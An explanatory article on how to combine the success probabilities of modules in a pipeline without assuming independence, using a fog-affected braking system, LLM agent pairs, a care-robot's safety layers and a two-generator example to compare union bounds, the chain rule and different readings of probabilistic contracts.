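# Conditional guarantees for pipelines of modules: combining success probabilities without assuming independence

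## Why is it hard to combine the success rates of modules in a pipeline?

A pipeline is a chain of modules in which each module takes the previous module's output as its input. A conditional guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that one module works, given that the modules before it worked. Engineers use these guarantees to estimate the reliability of a whole pipeline from evidence about its modules. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen et al., 2024) describes the classic robotics architecture, in which perception modules pass their outputs to planning and control modules. Perception is upstream of planning, and control is downstream of both.

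Dividing a system into modules turns one large task into several manageable ones that separate teams can develop independently. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) contrasts this advantage with newer designs in which a single learned module does everything. But the division also splits up the evidence about how well the system works. According to *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous driving scenarios, some researchers test components of driving software on tasks such as lane detection, while others test whole systems and count collisions and completed routes. An engineer who assembles a car from modules often has the component figures but needs to know how often the car will crash.

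### A braking pipeline and its contracts

An emergency-braking system can be built as a pipeline of four modules. A camera films the road, a second module estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from the images, a planner computes when and how hard to brake, and a controller turns that plan into brake commands. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for verifying machines with learned components, uses a similar system that takes the median of three distance readings, from radar, laser and camera.

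Each module needs a stated requirement before anyone can count its successes. This is usually a contract, which pairs an assumption about the module's input with a guarantee about its output. A module fulfils its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. In the example of Vin and colleagues, the maker of the radar guarantees a bounded distance error, assuming that the car in front has at least a certain width. The maker of the laser sensor gives a similar guarantee when there is no rain or snow. Neither maker promises anything outside those conditions. The camera, which relies on machine learning, comes with no guarantee.

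A downstream module's contract makes an assumption about the module upstream. The planner's contract might assume that the distance estimate is correct to within a metre and guarantee a plan that stops the car short of the vehicle ahead. The perception module's contract is compatible with the planner's if it guarantees at least that accuracy.

Real modules sometimes miss their guarantees, so the contracts need probabilities. A run is one approach to a slower vehicle. The success event S1 occurs on a run if perception (the camera and the distance estimate together) keeps its error within the bound. S2 occurs if the planner produces, in time, a plan that would stop the car within the distance the planner received, with a metre to spare. Scoring the planner against that distance, even when the distance is wrong, makes S2 well defined on every run. The planner could be scored in other ways, and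 the choice matters later. To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes that the controller and the brakes never fail, so the car stops safely whenever S1 and S2 both occur.

### Three probabilities and a foggy road

Three different numbers can describe how often these events happen.

- The marginal probability P(S1) is the share of all runs on which perception succeeds, whatever the planner does. P(S2) is the same for the planner.
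- The joint probability P(S1 and S2) is the share of all runs on which both succeed.
- The conditional probability P(S2 | S1), read "S2 given S1", is the planner's success rate among only those runs on which perception succeeded. It equals the joint probability divided by P(S1).

S1 and S2 are independent if P(S2 | S1) equals P(S2), meaning that knowing perception succeeded doesn't change the probability that the planner succeeds. The joint probability is the product of the two marginals if and only if S1 and S2 are independent.

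Now suppose 20% of runs take place in fog. Fog blurs the camera's images and makes the distance estimate worse. It also hurts the planner separately, because the vehicle ahead comes into view late and leaves little time to plan. Fog is a shared cause, a condition that affects the success of several modules. Within each kind of weather the two modules succeed independently, so we can multiply their success rates along each row of this table.

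| Weather | Share of runs | Perception succeeds | Planner succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| Foggy | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.5600 |
| All runs | 1.00 | 0.952 | 0.932 | 0.896 |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two rows above it:

P(S1) = 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.952

P(S2) = 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.932

P(S1 and S2) = 0.80 × 0.9801 + 0.20 × 0.56 = 0.896

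Deglurkar and colleagues split the failure probability of real systems in the same way. For a driving pipeline, they separate scenarios where another car is close from those where it is far away, and weight each type by its frequency in representative data.

Sorting the same runs by outcome instead of by weather gives the joint table, which fully describes how the two success events are related.

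| | Planner succeeds | Planner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception succeeds | 0.896 | 0.056 | 0.952 |
| Perception fails | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| Total | 0.932 | 0.068 | 1.000 |

The modules are independent in clear weather and independent in fog, but they are dependent over all runs. Five out of six perception failures happen in fog, which also makes the planner more likely to fail. As a result, the planner succeeds on 94% of the runs where perception succeeded, but on only 75% of the runs where it failed.

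### Two ways to combine the marginals

Suppose the engineer has only the two marginals, 0.952 and 0.932. The simplest step is to multiply them, which gives 0.887. This assumes independence, and the assumption is false here; the true figure is 0.896. The size of the error has a simple form in this example:

0.80 × 0.20 × (0.99 − 0.80) × (0.99 − 0.70) = 0.009

The first two factors are the shares of clear and foggy runs, and the last two are each module's drop in success from clear weather to fog. If fog harmed only one module, the other module's drop would be zero and multiplying the success rates would give the right answer. The error arises only when a condition varies between runs and affects both modules.

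The second method is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. In a thousand runs perception fails on 48 and the planner on 68. Even if no two of these failures fall on the same run, they spoil at most 116 runs, and at least 884 remain. So the joint success probability is at least

0.952 + 0.932 − 1 = 0.884.

The union bound makes no assumption about dependence between modules, but it requires both marginal rates to be correct for the same population of runs. A perception rate from sunny test tracks should not be combined with a planner rate from winter roads. Vin and colleagues use the union bound to combine contracts for different components. *Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety layers for agents that run on language models, gives the corresponding bound for three modules,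 which is that the probability that all three succeed is at least the sum of their success probabilities minus 2.

The union bound is conservative because it assumes that no two failures occur on the same run. In the fog example, 12 runs in a thousand contain both failures, and the bound counts those runs twice. If this co-failure rate is known, adding it back gives the exact answer, 0.884 + 0.012 = 0.896. With three modules, this correction can fail. Bensalem and colleagues list a version that adds back the co-failure rates of all pairs and present it as a lower bound, but it can exceed the true success probability. If three layers always fail together, on 10% of runs, their formula gives a success probability of 1.0, when the true value is 0.9. The formula subtracts each failed run three times, once per layer, and adds it back three times, once per pair, so it counts the run as a success.

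Multiplying the success rates gave too low a figure in the fog example, as it generally does when failures tend to coincide. Bensalem and colleagues make the same point about layers that share one language model, where assuming independence gives a valid figure that may be too pessimistic to certify a system that meets its target. An engineer who needs a success rate of 0.89 would wrongly reject the braking pipeline after multiplying.

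The error can also go the other way. Replace the planner with one that never fails in fog, because it slows the car down early, but that copes badly with fast traffic and succeeds on only 91.5% of clear runs. Its marginal is still 0.932. Perception is unchanged, so its marginal is still 0.952. The joint success probability has nevertheless dropped to

0.80 × 0.99 × 0.915 + 0.20 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.885,

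and multiplication, which still gives 0.887, now promises more than the pipeline delivers. The difference is small, but no safety argument should contain a step that can err on the unsafe side without any sign that it has done so.

### How far apart the answers can lie

The modules' separate success rates do not determine how often both succeed. If perception succeeds with probability 0.952 and the planner with probability 0.932, the probability that both succeed can be anywhere from 0.884 to 0.932, depending on how their failures are related. It is lowest when the two never fail on the same run, and highest when perception fails only on runs where the planner would have failed anyway.

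For two good modules, this range is tolerable. If each fails once in 100,000 runs, the pipeline fails between one and two times in 100,000, so the union bound overstates the failure rate by at most a factor of two. The range widens as modules are added and as their failure rates rise. Ten modules that each succeed on 95% of runs could all succeed together on anywhere from 50% to 95% of runs. Multiplying the rates gives 60%, but the rates alone don't show whether that is close to the true figure.

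Measurements on software agents show how wide the gap can be in practice. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports on pairs of agents that carried out missions together. When both ran the same language model, one agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected under independence. Both therefore succeeded on about 60% of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates predicts 38% and the union bound guarantees only 23%. Errors passed from the first agent to the second cannot fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when the agents received the mission separately and never saw each other's output. The association was weaker, but still present, when the agents used different models from different vendors. Even in the weakest case, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher when the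 other had failed, compared with about 5 times higher in the fog example.

Poor visibility can cause several parts of a driving system to fail together. The US road-safety agency NHTSA investigated Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies only on cameras to see the road, and published its first findings as *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). A separate function in FSD is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, this function missed the problem or warned too late, and FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare and airborne particles impaired the cameras on which both functions depend. Investigators chose these cases because they were crashes, so they show how the functions can fail together but not how often. The agency has since upgraded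 the inquiry, and in July 2026 it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

A warning function is a backup, so protection fails only when both parts fail on the same run. In the fog example, this happens on 1.2% of runs, nearly four times the 0.33% that independence predicts. Assuming independence therefore overstates how well a backup protects, although it understates how often a pipeline succeeds. The assumption is still common. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) bases its safety argument on approximately independent errors among a car's sensors, while acknowledging that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar (laser ranging). The paper treats missed objects and false detections as separate kinds of error, and on that basis describes the assumption as likely to hold.

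### What the suppliers leave out

The company that makes the distance estimator usually has no access to the planner, and the planner's developers may test it on recorded or simulated distances. Each can measure its own module's success rate, and normally reports that. Neither has observed the two modules running together, so neither can fill in the joint table. Testing either module more thoroughly on its own would make the table's margins more precise but leave its four inner cells as uncertain as before.

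Reporting success rates separately for each kind of weather would help, provided that both suppliers used the same weather categories and somebody knew how often each occurs in use. But guarantees often omit their conditions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of published guarantees for software-controlled machines, found that assumptions about perception appear less often with safety guarantees than with claims about feasibility or performance. Many analyses seem to assume accurate sensing without saying so, and a reader comparing two such guarantees cannot tell whether the same fog would invalidate both.

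Modules that each look acceptable can also fail when combined. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes simulated crashes of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, in bad weather and direct sunlight. The vision system was uncertain about the car ahead, the planner made poor use of that uncertainty, and the vehicle accelerated into the car. Neither module failed catastrophically, and the authors conclude that studying either one in isolation could not have revealed the problem. The upstream module's guarantee did not ensure what the downstream module needed. The braking example avoids this by design, because the planner's spare metre covers the error that perception may make, but even there the two marginal success rates are not enough to determine the pipeline's success rate.

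The engineer lacks the planner's success rate on the runs where perception succeeded. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, between accidents that begin with a perception failure and those in which the driving policy responds wrongly "even with perfect perception". In the fog example, this conditional rate is 0.941, slightly higher than the planner's marginal success rate of 0.932, because runs where perception succeeds are more often in clear weather. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying 0.941 by perception's success rate of 0.952 gives the true joint success rate, 0.896.

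## How does the chain rule remove the need for independence?

The chain rule is the definition of conditional probability, P(S2 | S1) = P(S1 and S2) / P(S1), with both sides multiplied by P(S1):

P(S1 and S2) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1).

In the fog example, the product is exact because the 952 runs on which perception succeeded cancel:

952/1000 × 896/952 = 896/1000, or 0.952 × 0.941 = 0.896.

This calculation works no matter how the two modules' failures are related. It requires only that perception sometimes succeeds, because the second factor is defined over the runs where it does.

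### Longer pipelines and guaranteed minimums

A third module adds a third factor, which is its success rate on the runs where the first two modules both succeeded. For n modules,

P(S1 and ... and Sn) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × ... × P(Sn | S1, ..., Sn−1).

Each factor is a fraction whose denominator is the numerator of the factor before it. Everything cancels except the last numerator, which is the probability that all n modules succeed.

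Engineers rarely know these factors exactly, but they may have a guaranteed minimum for each. Such a guarantee is called a conditional contract: a module succeeds with at least a stated probability, given that the upstream modules succeeded. If the minimums are p1, p2, ..., pn, the whole pipeline succeeds with probability at least p1 × p2 × ... × pn. To see why, note that the first module succeeds with probability at least p1. The second succeeds on at least a share p2 of those runs, so both succeed with probability at least p1 × p2. Repeating this step for each remaining module gives the bound for the whole pipeline.

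For example, the perception supplier might promise a success rate of at least 0.95, and the planner's developers might promise at least 0.94 on runs where perception succeeded. The product, 0.893, is a valid lower bound on the pipeline's true success rate of 0.896. As with the union bound, both promises must refer to the same population of runs.

### Where the dependence goes

The dependence between the modules is now inside the factor 0.941. Fog occurs on 20% of all runs, but on only 16.8% of the runs where perception succeeded, which raises the planner's success rate slightly:

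P(S2 | S1) = 0.832 × 0.99 + 0.168 × 0.70 = 0.941.

The other planner from the fog example, which never fails in fog but copes badly with fast traffic, has the same marginal success rate of 0.932. Its conditional rate is

0.832 × 0.915 + 0.168 × 1.00 = 0.929.

The two planners look identical when tested separately, but their conditional rates differ. Those rates lead to the correct joint rates of 0.896 for the first planner and 0.885 for the second.

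Another way to handle a shared cause is to condition on it, as in the weather table. Vin and colleagues have a rule that does this by combining two contracts on the same module, one for the conditions in which the sensor makers' guarantees apply and one for all other conditions. The rule weights each contract's success rate by how often its conditions occur. This works well when engineers can list the conditions and know their frequencies. The chain rule doesn't require anyone to identify the cause, but it does require the conditional success rate, which is harder to obtain than a marginal one.

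The difference between the two rates can be large. The experiments in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* included three sets of 6,000 missions in which one software agent handed its work to another. The first agent always ran the same language model, and the researchers varied the second agent's model. Their counts give the following success rates.

| Second agent's model | First agent succeeded | Both succeeded | Second agent's rate, all missions | Second agent's rate, given that the first succeeded |
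|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 3,634 | 3,582 | 62.8% | 98.6% |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 3,645 | 2,888 | 49.2% | 79.2% |
| Model from another vendor | 3,724 | 3,499 | 63.1% | 94.0% |

The second agent fails on more than a third of all missions, but almost never fails when an identical first agent has succeeded. This conditional rate includes the effects of both errors passed from the first agent to the second and missions that are hard for both, so there is no need to separate them. Here the researchers ran the two agents together, so they could also count the joint successes directly. The chain rule becomes useful when separate teams supply the factors.

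*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008), an early theory of probabilistic contracts, also multiplied success rates but assumed independence. In this theory, a contract can specify that some of its inputs are random and give their distribution. A module satisfies its contract at level 0.9 if, with probability at least 0.9 over the random inputs, the guarantee holds whatever values the other inputs take. Two modules with levels β1 and β2 together reach the level β1 × β2. The proof requires that the two contracts share no random inputs and that their random inputs are independent of each other.

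In the braking example, weather is a random input to both modules, so their contracts cannot be combined under this theory as they stand. An engineer could declare the weather random for perception only and require the planner's guarantee to hold in any weather. But the planner's level would then be at most 0.70, its success rate in fog. The product would be a valid lower bound on the pipeline's success rate, but it would be at most 0.67, far below the true rate of 0.896.

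### Why each factor needs all the earlier successes

A controller receives its input from the planner, so its developers might measure how often it succeeds when the planner succeeds, regardless of whether perception succeeded. Multiplying by that rate can overstate the pipeline's reliability.

In a new example, the controller can fail too. Perception succeeds on 80% of runs, and the planner succeeds on 90%, whether or not perception did. The controller succeeds on 80% of the runs where both earlier modules succeeded, and on all the runs where the planner succeeded but perception failed. This could happen if perception fails by missing the vehicle ahead and reporting an open road. The planner is scored against the distance it received, so its plan to keep driving counts as a success. The controller then only has to hold the current speed, which is easier than an emergency stop.

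| In a thousand runs | Runs | Controller succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and planner both succeed | 720 | 576 |
| Only the planner succeeds | 180 | 180 |
| All runs where the planner succeeds | 900 | 756 |

The bottom row gives P(S3 | S2) = 756/900 = 0.84. Using this as the third factor gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.84 ≈ 0.605, but the true rate is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576. The 180 runs in the middle row raise the controller's measured success rate, even though they cannot count as pipeline successes because perception failed.

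Replacing P(S3 | S1, S2) with P(S3 | S2) assumes that, once the planner has succeeded, the controller's chance of success doesn't depend on whether perception succeeded. This is weaker than assuming all three modules are independent, but it is still an independence assumption, and it is false here.

Measuring every pair of modules does not solve the problem either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* constructs an example with three components that each succeed on 60% of runs, where every pair succeeds together on 46.5%. All three could then succeed together on anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of runs. Multiplying P(S1), P(S2 | S1) and P(S3 | S2) gives 36.1%, which may be too high or too low. The range was narrower in the paper's data on four agents that attempted the same 717 missions. The pairwise rates alone placed the joint success rate between 50.8% and 55.7%, and the observed rate was 53.3%.

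The chain rule works in any order. In the fog example, an engineer could start with the planner's marginal success rate of 0.932 and multiply it by 0.961, perception's success rate on the runs where the planner succeeded. The product is again 0.896. But a perception supplier can hardly promise a success rate that depends on what a later module will do. When the factors follow the order of the pipeline, each team's factor depends only on its own module and those upstream.

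### Counting each failed run once

The chain rule also gives an exact formula for failure. Every failed run has exactly one module that is the first to fail, in pipeline order. The probability that at least one module fails is therefore

P(module 1 fails) + P(S1, and module 2 fails) + P(S1 and S2, and module 3 fails) + ...

Each term is the probability that all earlier modules succeed, multiplied by the next module's conditional failure rate. In the fog example,

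0.048 + 0.952 × 0.059 = 0.048 + 0.056 = 0.104,

which is 1 − 0.896. Perception is the first to fail on 48 runs in a thousand and the planner on 56. The union bound adds 48 and 68 instead, which counts the 12 shared failures twice.

This double counting grows when modules share causes of failure. For the two identical agents, the union bound gives 2,366 + 2,229 = 4,595 failed missions out of 6,000. The second agent failed on only 52 missions where the first succeeded, so the actual number of failed missions is 2,366 + 52 = 2,418.

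Almost all of the improvement comes from using conditional failure rates, and very little from multiplying instead of adding. If three modules each have a conditional failure rate of 5%, they all succeed with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, and subtracting the three rates from 1 gives 0.850. For the identical agents, the conditional failure rates are 39.4% and 1.4%. Subtracting both from 1 gives a success rate of 0.591, close to the exact 0.597 and far above the union bound's 0.234. But the gap between multiplying and adding grows in long pipelines with unreliable modules. With ten modules at 5%, multiplying gives 0.60 and adding gives 0.50.

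A module's conditional failure rate can be higher than its marginal one. The planner that does well in fog fails on 6.8% of all runs but on 7.1% of those where perception succeeded. Subtracting the conditional rates from 1 therefore gives a valid lower bound of 0.881 on the pipeline's success probability, slightly worse than the 0.884 from the ordinary union bound. The chain-rule product gives the exact probability, 0.885.

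The first-failure count depends on the order in which modules are counted, so it does not measure how much each module contributes to failure. A perfect perception module would prevent only 36 of the 48 failures in its term, because the original planner would still fail on the other 12 runs. Total failures would drop from 104 to 68 in a thousand. If the planner were counted first, its term would be 68 and perception's would be 36 for the same system.

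### Four bounds for a care robot

Bensalem and colleagues apply the chain rule to a robot that runs on a language model in an elderly-care home. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The language model writes a plan, which passes through three safety layers. A user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions, the home's policies, and ethical rules. An operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to act in the current surroundings. A functional layer controls the robot's movements to prevent collisions and excessive force. Each layer's guarantee serves as an assumption for the next layer's guarantee.

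The paper assigns the layers illustrative marginal success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, chosen with published results for similar components in mind. It then computes four expressions, labelled B1 to B4, for the probability that the whole system is safe.

| Expression | Information needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B1: union bound | Three marginal rates | 0.770 |
| B2: B1 plus the co-failure rates of all pairs | Also how often each pair fails together (0.02) | 0.830 |
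| B3: exact count of failed runs | Also how often all three fail together (0.004) | 0.826 |
| B4: chain rule | 0.95, then conditional rates of 0.94 and 0.96 | 0.857 |

B1 is the best possible lower bound if only the marginal rates are known. The 2025 paper *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* calls such bounds sharp, meaning that they can't be improved without further information. B2 adds back too much when all three layers fail together, and here it exceeds the exact value by 0.004.

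B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree for a single system. They differ because the illustrative inputs describe two different systems. If the operational layer succeeds on 94% of the runs where the user layer does, the marginal rates imply that both layers fail together on 4.3% of runs. B2 and B3 use 2%. With the co-failure rates used for B3, the conditional rates would be about 0.916 and 0.949, and the chain rule would give 0.826, matching B3. The comparison therefore overstates what the chain rule gains over the union bound. The paper reports a gain of 8.7 percentage points, but consistent inputs would give 5.6.

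The example also shows that a weak layer limits the whole system. If failing sensors cut the operational layer's marginal rate to 0.75, and its conditional rate falls proportionally, to 0.783, B4 drops from 0.857 to 0.714. Raising the other two factors to 0.99 would raise it only to 0.768. Because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, improving the other two factors cannot raise B4 above 0.783.

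Bensalem and colleagues also argue that engineers can certify each factor separately only if the three layers remain separate. If the operational and functional layers merged, for example, the robot would start to move without a fixed verdict on its surroundings. The chain rule would still hold for a merged design if someone could score the separate requirements after each run, but engineers would find it harder to assign each factor to a component that they could test and approve on its own.

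The conditional rates of 0.94 and 0.96 are higher than the marginal rates of 0.90 and 0.92 because the paper supposes that upstream filtering helps. The user layer blocks plans that would enter rooms during rest hours or take an active camera into a bathroom, so fewer difficult plans reach the operational layer. Without this benefit, the conditional rates would equal the marginal rates, and the product would fall to 0.787.

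According to the paper, the benefit depends on the deployment, and the architecture does not guarantee it. Filtering can even lower downstream success. For the planner that performs best in fog, the success rate falls from 0.932 to 0.929 because runs where perception succeeded contain less fog. The paper calls it conservative to assume that filtering has no benefit, but this assumption is safe only if filtering does no harm. If filtering removed the plans that the later layers handle best, the robot's true safety probability could be as low as 0.770.

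## What exactly does "given that the upstream module succeeded" mean?

The chain rule requires the planner's success rate on the runs where perception succeeded. But the planner's developers often write its contract, which consists of an assumption A, a guarantee G and a probability, before anyone has chosen a perception module. A contract like "the planner works with probability 0.95, given a correct distance" has at least three readings, and a planner that fails on half of its correct inputs can satisfy one of them.

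### Three readings of one contract

In the formulas below, A also stands for the event that the input satisfies the assumption on a given run, and G for the event that the output meets the guarantee. An input x includes everything that the assumption mentions. The planner's input therefore includes both the true distance and the estimate, because the assumption limits the difference between them.

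- An implication contract requires P(not A or G) ≥ p. A run counts against the module only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails.
- An average contract requires P(G | A) ≥ p. Under some distribution of inputs, the module succeeds on at least a share p of the runs with admissible inputs, which are the inputs that satisfy A.
- A pointwise contract requires P(G | x) ≥ p for every single admissible input x. It doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

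Under the implication contract, "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false, as in logic, so runs with bad inputs count as satisfying the contract. ScenicProver, Vin and colleagues' verification tool, uses this reading.

The original planner in the fog example has a different figure under each reading. Perception succeeded and the planner failed on 56 runs in a thousand, so the implication probability is 1 − 0.056 = 0.944. The average reading gives the planner's conditional success rate, 0.941. If the input also includes the weather, the best pointwise bound is 0.70, the planner's success rate in fog.

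### Why pointwise is the strongest reading

A pointwise contract implies the average contract with the same p, whatever the distribution of inputs. To prove this, add up the successful runs over all admissible inputs:

P(A and G) = Σ P(x) × P(G | x) ≥ p × Σ P(x) = p × P(A),

where both sums run over the inputs x that satisfy A. Dividing by P(A) gives P(G | A) ≥ p. If inputs vary continuously, the sums become integrals. Hampus and Nyberg, in *Formally Verifying Decompositions of Stochastic Specifications (With Proofs)* (2022), prove that version by dividing the admissible inputs into ever finer groups.

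An average contract in turn implies the implication contract with the same p. The only runs that violate the implication are those where A holds and G fails, so

P(not A or G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G | A)).

Because P(A) is at most 1, the right-hand side is at least P(G | A), which is at least p.

Neither step works in reverse. Suppose only 10% of a planner's inputs are correct, and it fails on half of those. Then P(A) = 0.1 and P(G | A) = 0.5, and the implication probability is

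1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The planner satisfies an implication contract at 0.95 mainly because its inputs are usually wrong. A planner that always failed would still reach 0.90. An engineer who knows P(A) can recover a bound on the average from an implication contract:

P(G | A) ≥ 1 − (1 − p) / P(A).

With p = 0.95 and P(A) = 0.1, this gives 0.5, which is the planner's actual success rate on correct inputs.

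Similarly, a module can have a high average success probability but still fail often on some inputs. Suppose 90% of the admissible inputs are of kind a, on which a module always succeeds, and 10% are of kind b, on which it succeeds half the time. Its average is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but its best pointwise bound is 0.5.

The readings differ only because of the distribution of inputs. If an implication contract holds under every distribution, it holds when every run receives the same admissible input x. A is then certain, so the contract reduces to P(G | x) ≥ p. Since x could be any admissible input, this is the pointwise contract.

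### How each reading composes

Suppose perception satisfies the planner's assumption with probability at least p1, and the planner has an implication contract at p2. By the union bound, the events "A" and "not A or G" occur together with probability at least p1 + p2 − 1. Whenever both occur, G occurs too, so

P(A and G) ≥ p1 + p2 − 1.

The same rule applies if perception has its own assumption, such as a clean lens. If a clean lens implies a correct distance with probability p1, and a correct distance implies a safe plan with probability p2, then a clean lens implies a safe plan with probability at least p1 + p2 − 1.

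For an average contract, the chain rule gives

P(A and G) = P(A) × P(G | A) ≥ p1 × p2.

Multiplying p1 by p2 requires that the event perception achieves with probability p1 be the same event A on which the planner's average is p2, with the same mix of inputs. A pointwise contract, which holds for every input in A, gives the same product for any mix.

For the same two probabilities, the product is always at least as high as the sum minus one. But a planner's success probability is different under each reading, and in the fog example the two formulas give the same result.

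| Planner's contract | Planner's figure | Calculation | Bound for the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 0.944 | 0.952 + 0.944 − 1 | 0.896 |
| Average | 0.941 | 0.952 × 0.941 | 0.896 |
| Pointwise | 0.70 | 0.952 × 0.70 | 0.666 |

The implication and average contracts both give the exact answer here, because their figures come from the pipeline the planner runs in. The pointwise bound is much lower, but it would hold for any perception module that succeeds on 95.2% of runs, in any mix of weather.

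An implication probability is risky to reuse with a different upstream module. For example, the planner that reached 0.95 did so because 90% of its inputs were wrong. In its original pipeline, the rule gives 0.10 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.05, which is correct. If the poor perception module is replaced with one that is right on 99% of runs, using the old probability gives 0.99 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.94. But if the planner still fails on half of its correct inputs, the pipeline succeeds on only 0.99 × 0.5 = 49.5% of runs. Better perception lowers the planner's implication probability from 0.95 to about 0.505, so the old contract no longer holds.

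### When the upstream guarantee differs from the assumption

Separate teams rarely choose the same event for the upstream guarantee and the downstream assumption. If perception guarantees an error of at most two metres and the planner assumes at most one, perception can succeed by its own definition without ever satisfying the planner's assumption. The planner's contract then gives no bound on the pipeline's success.

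A planner guarantee that averages over all admissible inputs may not hold when the upstream guarantee covers only a subset of them, even though every upstream success gives the planner an admissible input.

Suppose a planner lacks the spare metre of the running example, and its contract assumes an error of at most a metre in either direction. In the developers' tests, 90% of the estimates are slightly too short, which makes the car brake early, and the planner always succeeds on these. The other 10% are slightly too long, and the planner succeeds on half of them. These are kinds a and b from the earlier example, so the average success rate is again 0.95.

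Now connect a perception module that is within a metre on 98% of runs, but whose estimates on those runs are always too long. All its successes satisfy the planner's assumption, and all are of kind b. Multiplying the two contracts gives 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. The true joint success rate is

0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49.

A pointwise contract still holds after this change. The proof that a pointwise contract implies an average one also works when the sums run over any subset of the admissible inputs, so the success rate on every subset is at least p. The planner's pointwise contract is only 0.5, but it gives a valid lower bound of 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 for this perception module and for any other that meets the assumption equally often.

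If an engineer knows how common the subset was when the average was measured, the average still gives some information. On a subset that made up a share s of the admissible inputs, the success rate is at least

1 − (1 − p) / s.

For p = 0.95 and s = 0.1, the bound is 0.5, so the example is the worst possible case for a subset of that size. For s = 0.05, the bound is zero, so a module with an average success rate of 0.95 could fail on every input in the subset.

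With a narrower guarantee, an implication contract works better than an average contract, provided that its figure comes from the same pipeline. Whenever S1 and "not A or G" both occur, G holds because S1 implies A. The bound p1 + p2 − 1 is therefore still valid for the joint success of the two modules. The product from an average contract can exceed the true joint rate even when its figure comes from the same pipeline. If every input is admissible and perception counts only the 10% of kind b as successes, the product is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, but the true joint rate is 0.05. The implication bound is 0.1 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.05.

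In that case, the product is still a valid lower bound on P(G), the planner's overall success rate. A occurs at least as often as S1, so P(G) ≥ P(A) × P(G | A) ≥ p1 × p2. An engineer who has measured the average in the finished pipeline can therefore use the product if they need only the final guarantee, but not if they need both modules to succeed.

### Two generators and a cautious algorithm

Hampus and Nyberg use the pointwise reading. They describe a run by its traces, which record how each variable changes over time. A module's behaviour assigns each input trace a probability distribution over output traces. The module satisfies a contract if, for every input trace that meets the assumption, the output meets the guarantee with at least the stated probability. When the assumption fails, any success rate is acceptable. Under this definition, upstream modules can affect the module only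 through its input, so the input must include any shared cause, such as fog, that also affects the module directly.

The aim is to check whether a set of module contracts refines the system contract, meaning that any modules that satisfy their own contracts will together satisfy the requirement on the whole system. In *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)* (2023), Hampus and Nyberg illustrate the check with a main generator and a backup that the main generator must first charge.

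| | Assumption | Guarantee | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main generator | None | It supplies power for the first 6 hours | At least 0.7 |
| Backup | The main generator supplies power for the first 3 hours | If the main generator then fails, the backup supplies power for the next 2 hours | At least 0.8 |
| Whole system | None | At least one generator supplies power at all times in the first 7 hours | Over 0.45 |

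The main generator's guarantee is narrower than the backup's assumption, since a generator that lasts six hours has also lasted three.

The algorithm sorts all possible runs according to whether the system had power for seven hours, whether the main generator lasted six hours, whether it lasted three, and whether the backup met its guarantee. Six of the 16 combinations are impossible. For example, the main generator can't last six hours without lasting three. Each of the other ten gets an unknown probability, and these must add up to 1.

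The contracts then become linear inequalities. For the backup, the probability that its assumption and guarantee both hold must be at least 0.8 times the probability that its assumption holds. The algorithm also adds an inequality for the system missing its requirement, which means that power lasts seven hours with probability at most 0.45. It then uses the simplex method, a standard method for linear inequalities, to check whether any set of probabilities satisfies them all. If none does, a system whose modules satisfy their contracts must meet the requirement, and the algorithm returns "true".

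We can check this example by hand. The main generator lasts six hours on at least 70% of runs, and the backup breaks its guarantee on at most 20%. So on at least 50% of runs, the main generator lasts six hours and the backup meets its guarantee. Those runs all have power for seven hours, so the success rate cannot be 0.45 or less.

If the target were "over 0.50" instead, the inequalities would have a solution:

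| Run | Probability | Power for 7 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Main generator fails in the seventh hour, backup works | 0.50 | Yes |
| Main generator fails in the seventh hour, backup fails | 0.20 | No |
| Main generator fails in the fourth hour, backup works | 0.30 | No |

The backup works on 80% of runs overall, as the inequality requires, but on only 0.50/0.70 = 71% of the runs in which the main generator has lasted six hours. This solution is spurious, because a backup that satisfied its pointwise contract would work at least 80% of the time for every admissible input. It exists only because the algorithm replaces the pointwise contract with an average.

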